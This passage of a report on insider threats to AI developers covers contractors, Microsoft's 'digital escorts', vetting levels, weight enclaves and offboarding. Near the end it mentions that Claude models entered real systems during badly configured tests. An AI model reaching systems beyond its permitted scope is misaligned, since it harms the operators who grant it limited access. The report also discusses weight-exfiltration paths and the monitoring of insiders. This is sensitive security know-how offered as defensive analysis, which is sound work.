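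Operators can reduce this danger by giving the machine a new identity. Sakurai suggests that when they put a machine into use, they reset any information an attacker could later abuse to forge attestations. Intel's version of this reset changes an identifier so that endorsements of the old one stop working, according to the Ritual engineer's review. An operator could repeat the reset after every outside repair and only then add the machine to its approved list. This would not help if someone had left a device inside the machine. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection and tests for tampering and counterfeit parts in their draft.

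Machines that leave permanently need similar care. Sakurai's scheme lets an organisation withdraw its certificate when it sells or retires a processor, without waiting for the manufacturer to act. If nobody withdraws the certificate, customers will keep treating the processor as if it were in a guarded building. A technician could exploit this mistake, but an accurate inventory would prevent it at little cost.

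### What common data-centre standards leave out

An operator can pass a security audit without having addressed many of these problems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* in February 2026. The paper compared widely used standards, including the US government's main catalogue of security controls and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of data centres that train the most advanced models. It included sophisticated insiders among the expected attackers.

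Its main finding was that the standards were not written with AI training in mind. Many of the controls still apply, but developers and operators have to adapt them or improvise their own. Several of the gaps would matter if a technician or vendor's employee turned against the developer.

Training a model requires many chips to exchange huge amounts of data inside the building. Common defences focus on traffic entering or leaving the building, and the foundation found that ordinary segmentation and inspection are less useful on the fast internal connections. Someone who gets onto the internal network may therefore meet fewer barriers than in an ordinary office. Monitoring is also difficult at these speeds, and an operator may hesitate to stop a suspicious job because idle chips are expensive.

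The management network is another concern because an attacker who takes it over can spread damage across a whole cluster. It connects to small controllers in the servers that let staff restart them, update their firmware and repair faults remotely. Technicians and vendors' engineers may need it for legitimate work, so the foundation recommends isolating it and treating it as one of the most sensitive networks on the site. The physical attacks require both hardware access and software control, and these measures would also help keep the two separate.

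Developers save checkpoints, which are portable copies of a partly trained model's weights, so that they can resume training after a failure. The foundation found that existing standards do not adequately cover access to the systems that store checkpoints. For many insiders, a poorly protected checkpoint would be a much easier target than a processor's encrypted memory, and an AI assistant could probably help them recognise such a checkpoint.

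The foundation also notes that few companies make AI hardware, which limits buyers' power to demand better security. That makes it harder for a developer to insist on checks on a manufacturer's repair staff or on tamper-resistant chips. The largest developers may have enough buying power to get these measures even when smaller ones cannot.

These findings concern what the standards require of data centres, and a good operator may do far more. The analysis covers buildings that one company owns and uses for training, but many models run in shared cloud facilities, where staff from more companies enter the building.

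The US government has begun work on the same problem. In July 2026 its standards agency, NIST, published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps in AI infrastructure and proposes basic security measures. It is broader than the foundation's analysis because it covers the use of models as well as their training.

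Developers could restrict physical access sooner for their most sensitive work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that run finished models with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed near the machines. RAND believes companies could build them now with proven technology, but recommends them only for uses such as national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them impractical for most other work.

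## Cloud vendor engineers and Microsoft's digital escorts

Unlike data-centre technicians, a cloud provider's engineers can work on the machines from another continent. For nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department's rules barred them from using the systems themselves, so they sent commands to American "digital escorts" to enter. Some of the escorts couldn't tell what the commands did.

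The engineers had the know-how but could reach the systems only through escorts, who didn't have much know-how themselves. Nobody has reported that AI played any part. The case is still relevant because organisations commonly use escorts to guard against visitors they don't fully trust, and AI may change how much an escort has to understand.

### Why customers depend on the provider's engineers

When US government departments owned their servers, their own staff looked after them. Moving to the cloud handed that work to the provider. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) revealed Microsoft's digital escort system. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the people at Microsoft who work on it know how to fix it. An AI developer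 that rents its computers depends on its provider in the same way.

The provider's engineers can have different levels of access. Some have an administrator's account and enter commands directly. Under escorted access, an engineer supplies the commands and someone else enters them. An engineer with view-only access can look at a system but cannot change it.

A spy can learn useful things about a cloud system just by looking at it. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), proposed by a Republican member of the House of Representatives, lists what a person might learn, including the system's configuration, network layout, security controls and access logs. A repair session could therefore give a vendor's engineer the knowledge of a developer's systems that vendors' staff often lack.

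Customers also find it hard to check how a provider protects them. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that government reviewers could not vouch for the security of one of Microsoft's largest cloud products. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects sensitive information moving between servers, but the government approved the product.

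### How an escorted session worked

An engineer in China filed a work request, an escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met on a video call. The engineer might briefly describe the task, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and then send the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's cloud with little inspection. The systems held some of the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

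Staffing companies supplied many of the escorts. One such company, Insight Global, advertised for escorts in January 2025 at a starting rate of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a security clearance, but specific technical skills were only "nice to have". ProPublica compiled a list of more than 100 people who appeared to have worked as escorts, most of whom had recently left the military and so already had clearances. Insight Global says it assesses applicants' technical abilities and trains its hires, but one of its escorts told ProPublica that the training came nowhere near closing the skills gap.

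The pay may have risen since. Insight Global's *DoD Secret Cleared Escort* (2025), a job advertisement dated August 2025, offered $27 to $34 an hour. A version dated September 2026 offers $18 to $28, but it has a lower reference number, so it may be an old advertisement with a new date. In both versions, the escort takes "direction from the requesting engineers" and runs the commands they provide. Even an escort with the right skills would find it difficult to supervise people while taking direction from them.

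Lack of time was probably a smaller problem. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China, or less than one per escort per working day. The escorts also supervised engineers in other countries, but they seem to have had time to study the riskiest commands if they had been able to understand them.

### Why Microsoft used escorts

The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft had engineers all over the world. Officials suggested that it hire Americans to maintain the government's cloud, but Indy Crowley, who handled the discussions for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Digital escorts were "the path of least resistance", and Microsoft began using them around 2016.

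The standards agency NIST had already recommended escorts for maintenance workers without clearances, but it specified that the escorts should be technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts often weren't, which matters more in a remote session than in a building. A physical escort, of the kind the SL5 Task Force's draft standard would require, can notice without much training that a visitor has opened the wrong cabinet. In a remote session, the escort may see only text they can't interpret.

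Better pay alone would not have solved this. Fifty escorts at $18 an hour cost about $1.8 million a year in wages. Paying them $80 an hour, an invented rate for a competent engineer, would raise that to $8 million, little compared with government contracts worth billions. But the escort who spoke to ProPublica said the work varied too widely for anyone to learn all of it. Microsoft would have needed a qualified escort for each service, and someone who understands a service well enough to check every repair could probably make the repair. These escorts together would have looked much like the American maintenance team Microsoft had rejected because of its cost.

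### What Microsoft's safeguards could catch

Microsoft said that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' systems or data, and that escorts were trained to protect data and prevent harm. It also described an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States checks whether a request is safe. Automated reviews looked for flaws in code, and audit logs recorded activity on the systems.

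Indirect access is little safer than direct access if the escort enters whatever the engineer sends. Erickson acknowledged that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea", although he thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems. He said the escorts mainly provided a recording and a witness. The Lockbox review might have stopped some attacks, but Microsoft would not explain how it worked. If the reviewer saw only a description of the job, an engineer could have followed an innocent request with a harmful command.

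The Insight Global escort believed that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether they would catch it before the update did damage. For an AI developer, the delay matters more with theft than with sabotage. A developer that finds a file deletion in its logs can restore the file from a backup, but it can't make copied model weights secret again.

Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer misused the arrangement. Harry Coker, a former senior CIA and National Security Agency official, wondered whether it might explain some past attacks, but he offered no example. A government board that investigated China's theft of about 60,000 State Department emails in 2023 blamed Microsoft's security lapses and did not mention escorts. But the absence of a known attack is not very reassuring, because the escorts often could not have recognised one.

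### New rules and unpublished findings

Three days after the investigation appeared in July 2025, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for parts of the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce. ProPublica reports that the company would not say whether it would keep using escorts. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never have access to Defense Department systems. But in August, his office told ProPublica that escorted foreigners with view-only access might still be an acceptable risk for some work, depending on their country.

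In its 125-page security plan from February 2025, Microsoft told its customer that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel". The plan did not mention that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors. Microsoft paid an outside firm, Kratos, to assess its compliance, and said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. An AI developer could avoid a similar misunderstanding by asking its provider who writes the commands, who enters them, where both people work and who employs them.

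In September 2025, the Defense Department banned vendors from using staff in China on its systems. According to ProPublica, it also required escorts for other foreign workers to be technically qualified in the particular code or system, and required logs to identify the escort and the worker and record the commands and changed settings. The qualification rule addresses the main weakness, but it is also the expensive part, so vendors have a reason to interpret it loosely.

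Congress then put a ban into law. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) describes it as covering direct and indirect access by people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, adds that the ban applies even when an American supervises the work. But GovWin describes a ban on citizens of those countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under GovWin's description but not under Nextgov's. Neither version would reliably stop a North Korean worker using a borrowed American identity and a laptop in Virginia.

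The government has not published the results of its inquiries. Hegseth's office said in August 2025 that a first review was complete, but did not describe the actions it had identified. Later that month, according to ProPublica, he announced an outside audit and a new investigation into whether the engineers in China had put anything in the code. When the reporters revisited the story for a podcast in 2026, the department said it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

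### How AI affects the engineer and the escort

The engineers in China could already write commands that the escorts did not understand, so AI would add little to their advantage, but it could matter more for a less skilled visitor. An equipment supplier's support worker might know only a few routine repairs, all of which a moderately trained escort can follow. With an AI model, the worker can produce a long script that neither of them could have written. The escort now has to understand what the model can write, and the worker's job title and qualifications no longer indicate how hard that will be.

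AI also changes the risk from escorts, who fit the concern about AI supplying know-how better than the engineers do. An escort may be a poorly paid contractor with permission to enter powerful commands. A dishonest escort who did not know which commands to use could do only limited harm alone, and asking the visiting engineer for help would have been risky. The skills gap that made escorts poor supervisors may therefore have offered some protection against them, but AI weakens that protection because it can suggest the commands.

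Training has the same drawback, since an escort who can recognise an attack is better able to carry one out. That is a poor reason to withhold training, because a dishonest escort can learn the same things from a model. A better response is to limit the escort's account to approved sessions and to the system that needs repair.

### Whether AI can help the escort

An escort could also ask an AI model to explain each command or flag suspicious ones. Indirect evidence suggests that models can do this. An August 2026 article on Techdirt's *Renee Dudley* page describes a Microsoft meeting about the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview was finding in the company's software faster than Microsoft could fix them. In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in the document-sharing program SharePoint. A model that can find such flaws should be able to explain most maintenance scripts.

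Judging a live command is a different task, however, because the flaws in SharePoint were presumably mistakes, whereas a malicious engineer would try to make a harmful command look normal. The engineer could test versions on the same model in advance and send one that it did not flag. The model would also need access to everything the command runs. Given only the name "fix_servers.sh", it could judge the script no better than the escort could. Researchers could test directly whether AI helps escorts by giving them a mixture of honest and malicious commands, with and without AI help, and counting the attacks they stopped and the honest repairs they delayed.

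False alarms would be a problem even for a good model. Suppose escorts supervise 12,000 sessions a year, one in 10,000 is malicious, and the model flags 90% of malicious sessions and 2% of honest ones.

| | Sessions a year | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Honest | 11,998.8 | 240 |

Only about one alarm in 220 would be real. An escort who couldn't evaluate the alarms would soon learn to ignore them, especially with an impatient engineer on the call. But 241 alarms a year is about one per working day, which a single qualified engineer could probably investigate. On these figures, AI makes an unskilled escort useful if the escort must stop the session and pass each alarm to an expert. An escort who made the final decision would be much less useful.

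### Controls that depend less on the escort

A provider can ask the **customer to approve** each support session. This would at least have told the Defense Department that the sessions were happening, and the request could state where the engineer was. But the customer then has the same problem as the escort, because it pays the provider to understand the technical work it is being asked to judge. Staff who receive many requests may also approve them without checking them, especially when a system is down.

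Time limits prevent an engineer from keeping access after a repair, but they do little against someone who prepares an attack before the session begins. Even a short session can be long enough to carry one out. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in under an hour.

**Session recordings** help investigators and may deter an engineer who expects an expert to watch them, but they may not deter one whom a foreign government protects or coerces. The provider also has to keep the recordings secure, as annotation firms must with recordings of their workers' screens.

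The provider could also limit escorts to commands that a second engineer has reviewed and tested in advance. The escort would only need to choose the approved repair, and the system could reject anything else. This should work well for routine jobs, but unusual failures would still require new commands, and an attacker might claim an emergency to avoid the review. For those cases, the provider could send a qualified engineer, which would cost far less than having one in every session.

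The main cloud companies offer some of these controls. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval let customers approve or refuse many requests from the provider's staff to see customer data, though there are exceptions, such as some emergencies. Amazon says it designed its Nitro servers so that its staff can't log in to them. Confidential computing can further restrict what a provider's engineers see, as long as nobody attacks the hardware. ProPublica also asked Amazon, Google and Oracle whether they used digital escorts for government customers. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not reply. The contracts for the large clusters that AI developers rent are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell which controls apply to the machines that hold model weights.

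## How vetting and segmentation should change

A developer can protect itself from contractors and vendors' staff by vetting them more carefully, by limiting their access, or both. The SL5 Task Force has proposed rules of both kinds, which go well beyond current practice. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that runs the task force, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that even the best current practices at leading developers fall short of SL5. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the task force's leaders estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the first level that covers insiders.

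### Grading positions by access

Thiergart and colleagues propose that a developer give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people who look after model weights. The level depends on what the position can reach, so a subcontractor's technician could have a higher level than the developer's head of marketing. The developer would review each level every year and whenever the position's duties or access changed.

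| Level | Screening | Duties the person accepts | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Keep secrets, accept monitoring | Every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | More often |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Also give notice of travel and accept two-person approval | More often |
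| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Also follow rules for custodians of weights and accept restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

The disclosure form follows the SF-86, the questionnaire of more than 100 pages that applicants for a US security clearance fill out. A private company can ask similar questions, but it can't search intelligence agencies' files to check the answers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the most capable states.

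Requiring the form at every level suits permanent staff better than people on short projects. Katya, the Mercor annotator, had an introductory call 45 minutes after signing up for her second project, which would have left no time to fill in the form, let alone check it. The limit on second jobs is also hard to apply to freelancers, who may depend on several clients. A developer that wants a freelancer to work for nobody else would have to pay for that.

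The completed forms would need strong protection, because anyone trying to recruit an insider could use them to find contractors with debts or relatives abroad. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen its background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

The draft was still at version 0.1 after an update in June 2026 (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The task force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a working copy of the revised rule, gives developers two options. The government could investigate and clear their staff under a formal partnership, which offers the strongest assurance but may require new legal powers. Otherwise, developers would run the five-level scheme themselves. The revised rule no longer mentions the form or the interviews, which the task force may have left to its separate framework on sensitivity levels from November 2025. That framework also contains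 the detailed definitions of each level, so the standard alone does not specify which level a cleaner or a cloud engineer would have.

Rescreening would have made little difference at Opexus. When the company dismissed the Akhters, Muneeb had worked there for about 17 months and Sohaib for about 11. At the SenL-1 interval, neither would have faced a second check. At the SenL-5 interval, Muneeb would have had one about four months before he deleted the databases, but if it also covered only seven years, it would have missed his conviction again. An annotator whose project lasts a week would never reach a second check.

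### Escorts in the most sensitive rooms

The draft's strictest physical rules apply to "Red Zones", the hardened areas where staff can reach protected models. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people cleared to SenL-5 may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors' staff and people at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the developer must log what they do. Thiergart and colleagues would also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these areas. Keeping phones out would help against a worker who photographs a screen, as the Coinbase agent allegedly did.

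These rules are practical if outsiders visit only occasionally. If vendors make 20 three-hour visits a week and two SenL-5 employees attend each one, escorting takes 120 hours a week, the equivalent of three full-time employees. But if 100 technicians work full time in a large data centre and each needs an escort, the developer needs 100 escorts. It would do better to clear the technicians themselves to SenL-5, or to arrange the building so that far fewer of them enter the protected rooms.

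Every new SenL-5 escort is also a potential insider. A developer can limit this risk by clearing escorts to enter the room without giving them accounts on the machines inside. Escorts should also know what the repair involves, which Microsoft's digital escorts often did not.

### Treating contractors like employees

NPSA advises organisations to treat contractors like employees or, if they can't apply the same measures to both, to assess the risk and look for alternatives. The SL5 draft grades positions by access, which leads to much the same result.

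NPSA treats contractors as a distinct risk partly because of hurried recruitment, irregular pay, divided loyalty and poor treatment. A contractor may not feel part of the team, and the firm that supplies them may offer little support or supervision. A contractor may also move to a department whose managers don't know what the contractor is forbidden to do. Such moves are also a segmentation problem, because people easily keep their old access when they get new access.

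Stricter vetting could make some insider threats worse. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in commentary reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, cites compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. If a developer searches cleaners' bags but not executives', or records only contractors' screens, it may create the grievance it is trying to detect. Nobody knows how large this effect would be at an AI developer, but a developer can reduce it cheaply by applying each rule to everyone who enters the room or uses the system.

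Personnel records can reveal a grievance early, but another company usually holds a contractor's records. The draft would have a developer's security, legal and human resources staff share information about possible insiders. For a contractor, the developer may know about strange computer activity while the vendor knows about a dispute over pay. Sending every personnel file to the developer would be a serious invasion of privacy. A contract could instead require the vendor to report a short list of events, such as a dismissal or a suspected theft.

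NPSA also recommends a confidential way to report concerns about anyone with access, including managers. Contractors should be able to use it too. They may see things that employees miss, and a worker who can report an unsafe practice this way has less reason to take the complaint elsewhere. The *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) from Britain's Industry Security Assurance Centre also covers disciplinary practice and security culture, as well as screening and monitoring.

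### Employment law and unfair checks

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that developers match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. For most staff, they would check only immigration status and government lists. They would look more closely at the foreign ties of people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, and reserve the most rigorous checks for the few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards. The article is about foreign employees, but the same principle works for contractors.

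California law makes some of these checks difficult. An employer there that hires another company to investigate a candidate has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want a suspected spy to read its assessment. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the rules for defined, sensitive AI jobs.

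That exemption should stay narrow. A cleaner whom an investigator has confused with someone of the same name may be able to discover the mistake only by seeing a copy of the report. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of continuous monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, even for a door lock.

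Rules about foreign nationals could exclude many good people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, as is done under some US arms-export rules that cover regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, but it may reveal little about a support agent who has always lived in one country and has never worked for its government. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided what should count as equivalent screening outside the United States. Until developers can check overseas staff properly, they should give those staff less access rather than assume that local certificates are equivalent across countries.

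Checks on debt have a similar problem. US clearance guidelines treat financial vulnerability as a warning sign, and a person who owes money may well be easier to bribe. But low-paid workers are more likely to struggle with debt, and most of them will never steal anything. Rejecting everyone with debts would exclude many honest cleaners and annotators and still miss someone like O'Donoghue, who said the gang had threatened his family. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), the US intelligence director's rules for government vetting, require officials to treat people with fairness, dignity and respect. A private developer could do the same by explaining rejections and letting people correct errors.

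### What developers and the US government have promised

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made commitments in July 2023 that included investing in insider threat safeguards, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The annotation company Scale AI joined them that September. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the July commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

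Later policies were more specific about weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two people to approve access to its weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. But its security standard at the time did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. It therefore covered a cleaner without such access but might not have covered a cloud administrator. Google DeepMind's plan to protect some dangerous models only to SL2, which Nevo criticised, would not have covered insiders.

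The SL5 draft's acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The task force states that this doesn't imply personal endorsement, so it isn't evidence that their companies have adopted the rules.

In September 2026, leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (represented by its president), signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The article doesn't mention vetting employees or contractors. The controls mostly concern what models can do, so an auditor who checked only those controls could miss that a former contractor's badge still works. The companies also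 agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could use those meetings to agree on rules for suppliers they share.

The executive order that Trump signed the same day is less relevant. It directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" and begins work on a new legal definition, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

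A June 2026 memorandum offers more practical help. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that it directs agencies to protect leading models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Just Security adds that agencies may help willing companies with personnel vetting. The government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the developer only a recommendation. Such vetting would be most useful for the few technicians and administrators who can reach the weights, but it would not stop someone like Kurrle from lending a genuine clearance to an impostor.

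### Why segmentation should come first

In the earlier four-factor example, AI raised the expected number of capable insiders among 2,000 contractors from 0.01 to 0.1. The table compares ways to reduce that number, using the same invented figures.

| Situation | Willing | With the know-how | With a usable path | Expected capable insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
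| With AI | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| With AI, and vetting stops half of the willing | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| With AI, and segmentation removes 90% of paths | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| With AI and both measures | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

Vetting would have to stop 90% of the willing contractors to match segmentation in this example. That would be hard for any check, particularly because some people become willing only after a criminal approaches them. Vetting also turns away honest applicants. Suppose two of 2,000 applicants are willing, and a check stops half of the willing and rejects 5% of the honest. It would stop one dangerous person and turn away about 100 honest ones.

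Cutting the share of contractors with a usable path from 0.25 to 0.025 reduces their number from 500 to 50. A developer can find many of the 450 who would lose that path by checking accounts and door permissions, without judging anyone's character. Removing unnecessary permissions also works against people nobody suspected, and it is less likely to cause offence than interviewing them about their debts.

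Turnover makes the difference in cost larger. Suppose the 2,000 contractors stay for six months on average, so the developer needs 4,000 new ones a year. If a basic check costs $100 and a full investigation with interviews costs $3,000, giving everyone the full investigation costs $12 million a year. If only 50 positions need one, about 100 people a year fill them, and the total falls to $690,000, including basic checks for everyone else. The saving has to pay for the engineering work that separates the systems, but the developer doesn't have to repeat most of that work for every new contractor.

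Small developers may still struggle. In a study of how to govern AI security, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. A small company could begin by removing unneeded accounts and separating its model weights from its office network, before it can afford a building that meets the SL5 draft.

### Making the weights hard to remove

The draft's "Weight Enclaves" are an example of segmentation that can work against an insider of any skill level. These isolated networks hold the most sensitive models and run only approved code. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

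Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 185 days if the hardware allowed only 1 megabit per second to leave. The limit would work even if an AI model wrote a perfect copying program and nobody noticed it running. The delay would also give the developer many chances to find the leak.

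Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might make training across several distant sites infeasible, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Those disks also give couriers and technicians a new kind of access, so the developer should send the keys separately and never let the person carrying a disk control them. The draft already calls for two people to approve operations on weights, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

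This kind of segmentation doesn't protect everything. RAND's work on research secrets noted that developers can centralise weights, but useful ideas are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. A guard who overhears an idea can carry it out of the building. To protect such secrets, the developer has to limit who can enter meetings and read documents.

### Cleaners and guards

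Feasible checks for cleaners and guards include identity, right to work, references and, where the law permits, criminal records. The developer should apply them to substitutes too, because a cleaning company may send someone else when the usual person is ill. If there is no time to check the substitute, an employee can escort them, or the sensitive rooms can go uncleaned for a day.

Most cleaners don't need to enter sensitive rooms alone. They can clean those rooms during the day, when the people who work there are present, and their badges can be set to open only the rooms on their rota during their shift. Staff in the most sensitive areas can empty their own bins. Locked screens and disabled USB ports make the remaining visits less dangerous. These measures would leave a cleaner few opportunities to act on technical advice from an AI.

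Guards are harder to restrict because they have to respond to emergencies at night, but a developer can stop them from controlling the evidence of their movements. O'Donoghue was able to turn down the cameras' sensitivity at Sumitomo Mitsui. If a separate team elsewhere had controlled the settings and received an alert about each change, he would have needed another accomplice. During an alarm, two guards can enter a protected room together, and someone who works for neither guard's company can review the entry the next morning.

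### Data annotators

Annotation firms use too many people, often for very short periods, to interview every annotator. Confirming who is doing the work is more useful. A short video check at the start of a project, repeated occasionally, could catch some impostors and people who pass their account to someone else. It would not catch someone who lent their name to another worker but attended the video checks themselves. The firm should delete the recordings quickly to avoid building up another store of private data.

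The annotation platform should have no connection to the developer's internal systems, and its accounts should work nowhere else. Annotators don't need to know the names or locations of unreleased models. Deeper vetting makes sense for the firm's project managers and for engineers who can change finished datasets. The data checks described earlier are likely to help more against poisoning than a longer questionnaire.

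An annotator's access should end when the project ends. If it lasts as long as the annotator stays with the firm, they could keep the instructions for a cancelled project while working for a rival developer. Ending access won't erase what they have already copied or remembered, but it will limit what they can collect later.

### Outsourced support agents

A support company can check identities, references and criminal records, but the quality of those records varies between countries. Even with perfect records, the company could not predict who will accept a bribe next year. The developer should therefore put more effort into limiting what support agents can see on their screens.

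Letting support agents open a customer's record only while that customer is waiting for help would limit bulk copying, as it could have at Coinbase. The system could also pause an agent's account after an unusual number of searches, and hide addresses and payment details until the agent needs them. Customers' conversations with an AI developer's model may be more private than their billing details, so each customer should choose whether to share a conversation with the agent.

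Some support agents also need to help customers who are locked out of an account. The system can send the reset link to contact details that the customer registered earlier, and delay it if those details have just changed. An agent working with a criminal then can't simply redirect the link. This will annoy some customers who have lost both their phone and their email, and a small, better-vetted team can handle those cases.

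### Data-centre technicians

Expensive vetting is better spent on technicians, because a developer can't remove all physical access from the people who repair its machines. The developer should interview technicians who will open servers holding model weights, and check their references, before they start. It should also keep their work separate from software administration and have a second technician present for sensitive repairs.

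Field engineers need different arrangements because the manufacturer may not know whom it will send until the morning of the visit. It can keep a short list of vetted engineers for each site and send the site the engineer's name and photograph before the visit. If someone else arrives, the site can provide an escort or postpone the repair. Postponing will be expensive when chips are idle, so a developer should agree on the rule before the first emergency.

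The contract has to cover subcontractors too. Thiergart and colleagues propose passing security requirements from the main supplier to its subcontractors and investigating suppliers several steps further down the supply chain. But a contract clause doesn't prove that anyone carried out the checks. The developer could pick a few recent visitors each month and ask the supplier to show when it checked them, who did it and what it covered. This would reveal neglected checks without giving the developer everyone's personal file.

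### Cloud and hardware vendors' staff

A developer can ask its cloud provider to grade the provider's own positions by access, since the developer cannot realistically interview thousands of the provider's engineers. The SL5 draft would extend sensitivity levels to some outside developers of hardware and critical components. A large provider may refuse to adopt one customer's scheme, especially if the customer is small, but it would find it harder to refuse a standard that all the leading developers shared.

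Segmentation is the more practical option for most of this staff. Besides using the time limits and customer approvals described earlier, the developer can keep its encryption keys outside the provider's control. It should reserve the most thorough vetting for the few engineers who could defeat these controls, such as those who can change the firmware on many machines.

### Offboarding and expiring access

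Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST's existing controls, which already cover departures. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services, reproduces those controls in *Personnel Security (PS)*, which applies to both an organisation's own staff and external personnel. The organisation must disable a departing person's access within a time it chooses and recover their equipment. It must also require outside providers to report when someone with a badge or account leaves or changes jobs.

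The time limit matters when turnover is high. With 4,000 departures a year, about 11 contractors leave every day. If vendors report departures once a month, accounts stay open for an average of about 15 days after a contractor leaves, and around 160 former contractors have a working account at any moment. If accounts expire each week unless a manager renews them, the average falls to about 3.5 days, and fewer than 40 former contractors have a working account. Weekly expiry also works when a vendor forgets to report a departure, but it fails if managers renew every account without checking.

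Access should end faster when someone is dismissed. The vendor should tell the developer before the dismissal meeting, so that all of the person's accounts stop working when it starts. The developer also has to change shared passwords, cancel the badge and lock any laptop. It should organise these steps by person rather than by account, because one forgotten login can leave the person with access. When Opexus dismissed two brothers, it disabled one's access but overlooked the other's.

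An honest contractor whose project has ended may find a sudden loss of access insulting. A developer can explain the procedure on the contractor's first day and apply it to everyone, including its own engineers. It can then restore access to harmless things such as payslips through a separate system, because leaving people unable to collect their final pay would create an avoidable grievance.

### Testing segmentation with AI

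The earlier example assumed that AI changes only the share of contractors with the know-how. But an AI agent may also find a path that nobody at the company knew about, such as an old account with broad permissions. A developer that counts only the paths its own staff can find will probably underestimate the problem.

A developer could test what an ordinary support worker's account exposes by giving AI agents such an account, along with the instructions and knowledge a real worker has, and recording what they can reach in a week. The test should run in a copy of the systems or under strict limits, because Claude models have entered real systems during badly configured tests. The developer can then close any path that led the agents to something valuable. Even if they find nothing, a more capable model might succeed six months later, so the developer should repeat the test when models improve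 or its systems change.

The developer could also run the novice experiment proposed earlier, giving one group an AI model and the other a search engine, with a harmless file as the target. If both groups failed, the segmentation would have worked, at least against these volunteers. If only the AI group succeeded, the developer would have direct evidence of uplift. If both succeeded, the account would be dangerous even without AI.
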